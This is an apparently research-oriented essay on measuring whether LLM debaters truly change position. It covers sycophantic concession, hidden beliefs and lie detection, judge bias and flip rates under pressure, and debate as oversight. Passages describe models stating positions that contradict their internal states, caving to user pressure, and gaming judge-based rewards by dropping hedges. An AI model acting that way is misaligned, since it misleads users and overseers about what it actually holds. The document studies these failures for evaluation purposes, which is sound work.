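In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, Gemma's answers and its factuality readings mostly changed together. The text after the chakras conversation contradicted what the model had represented at the start but matched the reading taken at the same time. To call the text a misreport, we would need some reason to treat the earlier reading as the model's real view.

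Readings taken in the same turn as the concession are better evidence of a mismatch. For example, Ni and Zou found that some agents that conceded still represented a fact their old answer relied on. Off-the-record replies can also differ from public ones within a turn. But Ni and Zou's result concerns a premise, and the off-the-record comparison is between two pieces of text, so neither shows that an agent holds a lasting position.

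Whether an evaluator finds the text honest or misleading can also depend on how they measure the internal state. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took four measures of confidence from the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B: a stated number, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, a probe fitted to first answers, and the probability the model gave, when asked, that its answer was true. When a user repeated the question, the stated number fell by 0.10 on average, likelihood rose by 0.14 and the probe rose by 0.15, while the last measure hardly changed. When the user pushed a wrong answer, the last measure fell by 0.26 and the probe by only 0.03.

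The probe was trained to predict whether first answers were correct, but its score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The score therefore seemed to follow whichever answer the model was now giving. On questions left out of the probe's training, the score still rose for wrong answers that stayed wrong in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, but not consistently in the other four models tested.

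The choice of reference point matters too. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes the truth from the answer a model gives most often when sampled repeatedly, since that usual answer can be wrong. If A's opening call for abolition was an unusual sample, its concession would bring the text closer to the model's usual answer. A concession can also bring the text closer to the truth. Pressure from a fairly confident user made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon its wrong commitments more often than its correct ones, by an estimated 51 percentage points.

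### Three positions on a conceding agent

Some researchers think models have positions that they can hide. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for a belief that a model expresses consistently across related questions, so that it can count a contrary statement as a lie. It found that larger models passed these consistency checks more often. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the philosophical side of this view, arguing that training to predict the next word doesn't stop a model from representing the world.

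Hidden positions may exist even where nobody can detect them reliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 test models whose written reasoning revealed beliefs that contradicted their statements. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning did better, partly because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

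On the role-play view, a model has only dispositions to answer in certain ways in certain contexts, but these can be fairly stable. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that base models fluctuate between voices and personalities, while further training gives assistants a more robust character. So an assistant's usual answer may be predictable and still not be what the model "really thinks" while it plays another character.

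The remaining approach replaces the question with one about predicting further answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgments and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number between 0 and 1, *z*, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the chance of "yes" follows

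logit p_j = α_j + β_j logit(z)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and α_j and β_j describe how the model makes that decision. With z = 0.6, α = 0 and β = 2, the chance of "yes" is 69%. If the model's responses were unrelated, no value of *z* could predict them. For the most capable models, a *z* estimated from some responses ranked the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

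These views predict different answers if A concedes and the experimenter then asks about fares in a fresh context. But a fresh context removes B's arguments as well as B, so the model would probably answer "abolish" again even if those arguments had fully persuaded A. Returning to the first answer therefore doesn't prove that A was hiding its view.

The test procedure can also guarantee that a model repeats its answer. Tran took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had twice answered wrongly and asked them again in a new chat, and the model got none of them right. But the program always chose the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer whatever position the model has. To test whether that position is stable, an experimenter has to reword the question and sample several answers.

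If the experimenter does this and also includes B's arguments as an unsigned text, a model A that was hiding its position from B should still answer "abolish" across different wordings and assigned audiences. If B's arguments persuaded A, it should answer "keep". The role-play view predicts that the answer will depend on which character the new prompt cues. A prompt addressed to a transport campaigner might produce "abolish" and one addressed to a city treasurer "keep", and there would be no reason to call either answer the real one. If the prompt cues only the ordinary assistant, this view predicts the assistant's usual answer, which may well be the one A gave first.

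The predictive approach doesn't favour either answer in advance. It tests whether A's opening answer, its concession or a probe reading best predicts the new answers, and how well it does so on other prompts. If the opening answer predicts fresh copies well and the concession predicts copies that continue from turn 4, both are useful, the first for describing how the model answers from a fresh start and the second for describing how it answers after that much of the debate.

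Smolin and Wilder found evidence of such a split between a model and a particular run of it. They had two models reason about each case several times and sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. Evidence from one run usually helped to predict another, but evidence from the same run generally predicted better. In the fares example, answers from a fresh context would be evidence of the model's general leaning, while answers from a copy of the conversation would be evidence of A's leaning after the debate.

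Their experiments involved unknown facts and single decisions. To use the method on bus fares, an experimenter would need a set of related choices, such as whether to sign a petition for free buses and whether to vote for the budget that pays for them. If no single number predicted those choices, it would be hard to say which position A had misreported by conceding.

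## How should text-based stance scores be validated and used?

A score computed from a debate transcript can be wrong in several ways. It may change when a judge rereads the same message, or it may be perfectly repeatable and measure politeness. Psychologists who design questionnaires check for these problems separately, and debate evaluators can do the same:

- *Reliability*: repeating the measurement gives the same score.
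- *Convergent validity*: the score agrees with other measures of the same thing.
- *Discriminant validity*: the score doesn't follow things it isn't supposed to measure.
- *Predictive validity*: the score forecasts something the evaluator observes later.

The table gives a test of each property for each kind of score.

| | Conviction | Coherence | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Reword the judge's instructions and rescore the same messages | Have a second judge look for contradictions in the same transcript | Rerun the debate and compare the stopping rounds |
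| Convergent | Compare with how often the agent repeats its answer in 20 new runs | Compare with the contradictions that human readers mark | Compare with a human count of new arguments per round |
| Discriminant | Add a compliment to the opponent; the score should stay the same | Paraphrase every message; the score should stay the same | Make every message friendlier; the stopping round should stay the same |
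| Predictive | Check whether high-scoring agents keep their answer after a new challenge | Check whether high-scoring agents answer related questions consistently | Run three more rounds and count new arguments and changes of stance |

A stance score that passes one test may fail another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' questionnaire scores with a second questionnaire and with ratings of their behaviour. The gap between self-report and behaviour in its title is a reason to test whether scores predict behaviour, even when two sets of stated answers agree.

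### Is the judge consistent?

Some evaluators measure a judge's reliability by how closely its marks on different checklist items agree. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that this coefficient depends mostly on the texts being marked. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.72% of its marks wrong. The coefficient was 0.5223 for those marks and 0.5231 for marks with no errors. In simulations with the same error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. A mediocre judge could therefore look reliable on a set of debates that mixes very timid and very emphatic agents.

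To test the judge itself, an evaluator has to vary the judge's instructions or compare its marks with correct ones. It also helps to report false positives and false negatives separately. Zhu's judge credited 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked but missed 0.1% of those it contained. A judge with similar error rates would record many concessions that nobody had made in a debate.

When a judge compares two agents, the order in which they appear can change the verdict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open-weight models choose the better of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Newer models were much less sensitive to order on a different task in *Jagged Judges* (2026), in which researchers at Meta tested nine judges on safety, toxicity, AI-text detection and political responses. Swapping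 the order of two opposing arguments changed only 2% to 6% of their verdicts.

### Does the score move when it should?

A judge that gives every message the same rating is perfectly consistent, so a test of stability also needs a test of sensitivity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on seven judges that rated whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the format, register or word order. Others made the claim stronger or broader, and three human annotators checked that they did.

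The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. A conviction score should detect when a hedge is removed or an intensifier is added, but the judges changed their verdict after only 21.0% of the hedge removals and 23.5% of the added intensifiers.

The figures probably understate what a conviction judge can do. Chen and colleagues set each judge's cutoff so that the judge would stay stable on at least 90% of harmless edits, which makes it somewhat less sensitive. They also asked the judges about evidence, and a judge asked about tone should pay more attention to hedges. But an evaluator can easily repeat the test by changing A's "I still favour abolition" to "I might still favour abolition" and checking whether the conviction score falls.

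### Tone, style, length and shared families

Tone can change how much agents say they agree without changing their answers, as it did in Qian's debates. The experimenter usually sets the tone, so it is the easiest confound to control. An evaluator who can't assign tones before the debates should compare only turns with the same tone instruction.

A model's house style is harder to remove. An evaluator can subtract the model's usual conviction score from its score on a topic such as bus fares, but hiding the model's name from a judge doesn't hide its style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that self-preference disappeared when judges rated choices from a shared list,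 where there was no writing style to recognize. Labelling a choice as the judge's own still raised its score, so evaluators should hide names even though the style will remain.

A poor judge can agree with human labels by relying on length. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length and formatting, and these matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set of paired answers, where guessing would match 50%. Before accepting agreement with human labels as evidence of validity, evaluators should check how well word count alone predicts those labels.

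Lengthening a message without changing its meaning is difficult. Chen and colleagues tried to pad sentences neutrally, but their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which introduce a new claim. Even after the researchers removed these, annotators disagreed about whether extra detail strengthened a claim. Asking all debaters for messages of similar length is safer.

Judges may also favour debaters from their own model family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others can't establish this, because a Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers because they are better. When Awuni and colleagues made this comparison, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi, another model family, had almost none. When they instead compared different judges on the same answers, both families had a bias of 7.6 points. The average over four families was 6.7 points. They studied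 preferences between answers, so the bias in conviction scores could be larger or smaller. An evaluator can measure the bias in conviction scores by having judges from several families score the same debater.

### Jagged Judges

*Jagged Judges* also tested how judges respond to challenges to their verdicts. It first collected verdicts without any pressure. Repeating the request, adding random characters to the prompt or swapping the order of arguments changed 2% to 9% of these verdicts, depending on the judge. The judges then faced scripted challenges over ten turns, which expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, appealed to expert authority, and falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed. In the final test, another model wrote a new challenge each turn in response to the conversation so far.

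The judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted challenges and 62% to 91% against an adaptive persuader. In the second range, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. The averages by turn suggest that about half had changed by turn ten. The researchers also chose difficult items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, scripted challenges changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, but the persuaders did as well as before.

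Between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those the persuaders caused. This doesn't necessarily mean that pressure is more likely to change correct verdicts than incorrect ones. If a judge is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no items and changes verdicts at random, 60% of its changes will also move away from the correct label.

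The 2% to 9% range is the most relevant for scoring debates, because nobody challenges the verdict of a judge that reads a finished transcript. The higher figures matter more for the debaters, which do face challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable model under repetition, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. An agent that gives the same answer 20 times may still abandon it after one objection, so a test meant to predict whether an agent will keep its position should include an objection.

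The response scale also affects the results. After one expression of mild doubt, judges changed 14.0% of yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.5% of ratings from 1 to 5, partly because a rating had to move at least two points to count as a change. Evaluators should account for this when comparing flip rates between fixed-choice debates and those scored on a Likert scale.

Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure was the best warning sign that verdicts on an item would change. The size of the judges' majority had an average rank correlation of 0.59 (ignoring the sign) with how often the verdicts changed, compared with 0.42 for one judge's consistency over repeated runs. If several judges disagree about whether A has conceded, an evaluator should mark the turn as uncertain.

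### Checking a framework against human readers

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose several measures of how a debate proceeds. *Responsiveness* is high when agents move towards the others' positions and justify the move. *Influence asymmetry* is high when one agent causes most of the movement. *Balance* is high when views converge gradually, without collapsing in one round or swinging back and forth. *Engagement* is how far agents move, weighted by the quality of their reasons:

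E = (1 / (N(T − 1))) Σ_i Σ_{t=2..T} q_i,t |x_i,t − x_i,t−1|

Stance runs from −2 to 2, and an LLM judge rates the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1. Suppose agent A's stances on free buses are 2, 1, 1 and −2, agent B stays at −2, and every message has a quality of 0.5. A's stance changes by 1, 0 and 3, so engagement, averaged over two agents and three changes each, is 0.5 × 4 / (2 × 3), or 0.33. If A had stayed at 2, engagement would be 0, which counts as a failure in the framework even if B's arguments were terrible.

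The researchers tested discriminant validity by instructing agents to misbehave. When agents refused to change position, engagement fell by 81% and responsiveness by only 18%. When agents ignored each other, responsiveness fell by 79% and engagement by 21%. A dominant agent mainly affected the asymmetry measure, and early collapse mainly affected balance. This method is a good model for testing conviction and coherence scores, although some of the results follow from how the measures are defined. For example, engagement is defined by movement, so it necessarily falls when agents refuse to change position.

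They then showed people 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 on politics and asked which debate in each pair was better. The average of the process measures matched people's choice 70% to 75% of the time, depending on the topic and the models debating. An LLM judge matched it 56% to 63% of the time. Judging debates by whether the agents reached consensus matched it 51% to 57% of the time, barely better than guessing.

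The result is strong evidence against using consensus as a sign of quality. It is weaker evidence that the process measures capture good deliberation in general. Readers were instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, and the measures are formulas for most of these qualities, so the agreement between them is unsurprising.

The framework was also tested against known answers. On multiple-choice questions where most agents started out wrong, debates with high process scores ended with the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. But a wrong majority can't recover unless somebody changes their answer, which itself raises engagement. On the same questions, accuracy rose from low to moderate process scores and then levelled off or fell, so more movement isn't always better.

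### Prior answers and assigned sides

To interpret a debater's conviction about an assigned side, an evaluator needs to know which answer the debater would give if no side were assigned. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured that answer before the debates. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions five times each and took each model's most common answer as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model's answer changed, leaving 145. The models debated both sides of these questions in front of a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge.

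All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their prior answer. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it generally preferred those that went against the model's prior answer, rating them clearer and more relevant. Scoring argument quality could therefore rank a model's two performances in the opposite order from counting wins.

It isn't clear that holding the belief made the models persuasive. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, whoever was arguing for it. If the debaters and the judge mostly shared views, the side that matched a debater's prior answer would win because the judge already favoured it. A better test would take two debaters with opposite prior answers to a question and have each argue for the same side, so that only the prior answer differed.

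Letting agents choose a side doesn't guarantee sincerity either. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's prior answer, the model often chose the side the judge would favor. Models rarely departed from their prior answers when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

When sides are assigned, an evaluator should first record the agent's own answer, then have it argue both sides. If the agent sounds equally certain for and against free buses, the evaluator cannot infer from that certainty which policy the agent would choose.

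### Rare changes and false alarms

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose that 5% of turns contain a real change of position, which is close to the 4.1% to 5.2% of turns in which Qian's agents switched options. Suppose also that a judge detects 90% of real changes (its *sensitivity*) and correctly passes 90% of the other turns (its *specificity*). In 1,000 turns:

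| | Judge flags a change | Judge flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No change | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 turns the judge flagged (32%) contain a real change, so most of the flags are false positives. The judge is much more reliable when it does not flag a turn, because only 5 of the 860 unflagged turns contain a change.

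The raw total is misleading as well, since the judge reports changes in 14% of turns. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. It recovers the overall rate but can't identify which of the 140 flags are right.

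An evaluator also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled turns. With 100 changed and 100 unchanged turns, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 7 points either way, even with unlimited debates, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. Labelling 1,000 unchanged turns instead of 100 cuts the margin to about 2 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

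A judge may also miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. The judge that checked multi-turn transaction agents in *Catching One in Five* (2026) had a sensitivity of about 0.2. A stance judge with that sensitivity and no false alarms would flag only 1% of turns when 5% contained a change, and an evaluator could easily conclude that the agents never changed stance.

The simplest way to make flags more trustworthy is to check for stance changes where they are common. In Qian's mixed-family debates, 55% of agents that strongly agreed with an objection switched options. If the judge were just as accurate on those turns, about 92% of its flags would be correct. Requiring two judges to agree would also raise the share of correct flags in the original example from 32% to 81%, but only if the judges made independent mistakes.

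Researchers need to define "real change" before anyone can label it. Human readers can tell whether a message states a different position, but not whether the agent would give the new answer if asked again.

### Scores as rewards

A developer might want to train debaters to get better scores. Suppose an agent's first answer to two-option questions is right 70% of the time, and its opponent always argues for the other option. The next table compares three ways the agent could behave.

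| Behaviour | Average reward for keeping its side | Average reward for agreeing | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 70% |
| Always gives in | 0.0 | 1.0 | 30% |
| Changes only when wrong | 0.7 | 0.3 | 100% |

Rewarding firmness favours the stubborn agent over the one that always ends up right, and rewarding agreement favours the compliant agent. Adding the two rewards doesn't distinguish the agents, because each then gets 1.0.

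Rewarding confident wording also lets an agent raise its score by leaving out hedges, even if it is no more likely to repeat its answer. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can exploit any distinction its judge fails to make. If a judge can't distinguish a real change of position from a polite concession, training on its agreement score will produce whichever is easier for the model to write.

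Some firmness is still useful, since Du and colleagues found that more stubborn agents reached better answers. But a reward has to depend on why an agent keeps or changes its position. When there is an answer key, developers can reward accuracy directly. Otherwise, they can build conversations in which the right response is known, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, and reward an agent for keeping its position when its opponent merely insists and revising it when given valid evidence. For ordinary debates, using the scores only for diagnosis is safer.

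### When the text is enough

For some purposes, an evaluator needs only the transcript. If a committee of agents decides by vote, the stated votes determine the result, whatever its members would have said in private. Counting only the stated votes may not make the decision worse, since votes read from activations were mostly no more accurate than stated ones in Ni and Zou's debates.

Debate as an oversight method doesn't require sincere debaters either. Somewhat like lawyers in a trial, each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, whatever they believe about their own side. Carro and colleagues describe the central assumption as being that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater rewarded for winning will point out false claims, and the judge can check the arguments without knowing what either side believes. To evaluate debate as an oversight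 method, we should measure whether it leads judges to correct answers and whether debaters answer the strongest objections, both of which are visible in the text and the verdict.

This argument applies only within the debate. A company that wants to use the winning agent as a transport adviser needs to know what the agent will recommend when nobody has assigned it a side, and a high conviction score doesn't show this.

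### An evaluation protocol

1. Decide what the scores are for. If the question is only what the group decided, record the stated votes and stop here.
2. Define each measure before running any debates, including how to count neutral turns and what qualifies as a new argument.
3. Ask each agent the question privately before the debate, 20 times and in several wordings. If the debate has assigned sides, have every agent argue both.
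4. Run the debate with the same tone instruction and length limit for everyone, and save all prompts and settings.
5. Choose at least two judges from model families that aren't debating. Hide the debaters' names, tone instructions and assigned sides, and show comparisons in both orders. Record every response that the program can't interpret. Zhu lost 30 of 210 this way, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes such failures in its assessment of a judge's reliability.
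6. Have people label a sample with many unchanged turns and at least 100 changed ones. Don't select turns because the judge flagged them, since this would distort its measured error rates. Then edit some messages to add compliments or remove hedges, and check that only the right scores move.
7. Copy the conversation at several points and ask each copy the original question, on and off the record. Run a no-peer control from the same starting point, and use neutral filler in place of the peer's argument to test the effect of that argument.
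8. Challenge the agent's final answer with a new argument, and separately with mere insistence.
9. Report every measure on its own line, with its uncertainty and the judge's error rates. Don't combine them into one stability score.

A report on the bus-fare debate might look like this, with invented results for the private questions:

| Measure | Result for agent A |
|---|---|
| Stated side, turns 1 to 4 | abolish, abolish, none, keep |
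| Agreement with B's message | nothing to answer, partial, high, full |
| Conviction about fares | +1.0, +0.8, no score, −1.0 |
| Contradictions between messages | 2 of 6 pairs, both after an open concession |
| New arguments | none after turn 2 |
| Private answers before the debate | "abolish" in 12 of 20 |
| Private answers after turn 4 | "abolish" in 11 of 20 |
| No-peer control | "abolish" in 12 of 20 |

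A clearly changed its public answer, but its private answers barely moved. With only 20 answers per condition, though, a real shift in its private answers of up to about 30 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.
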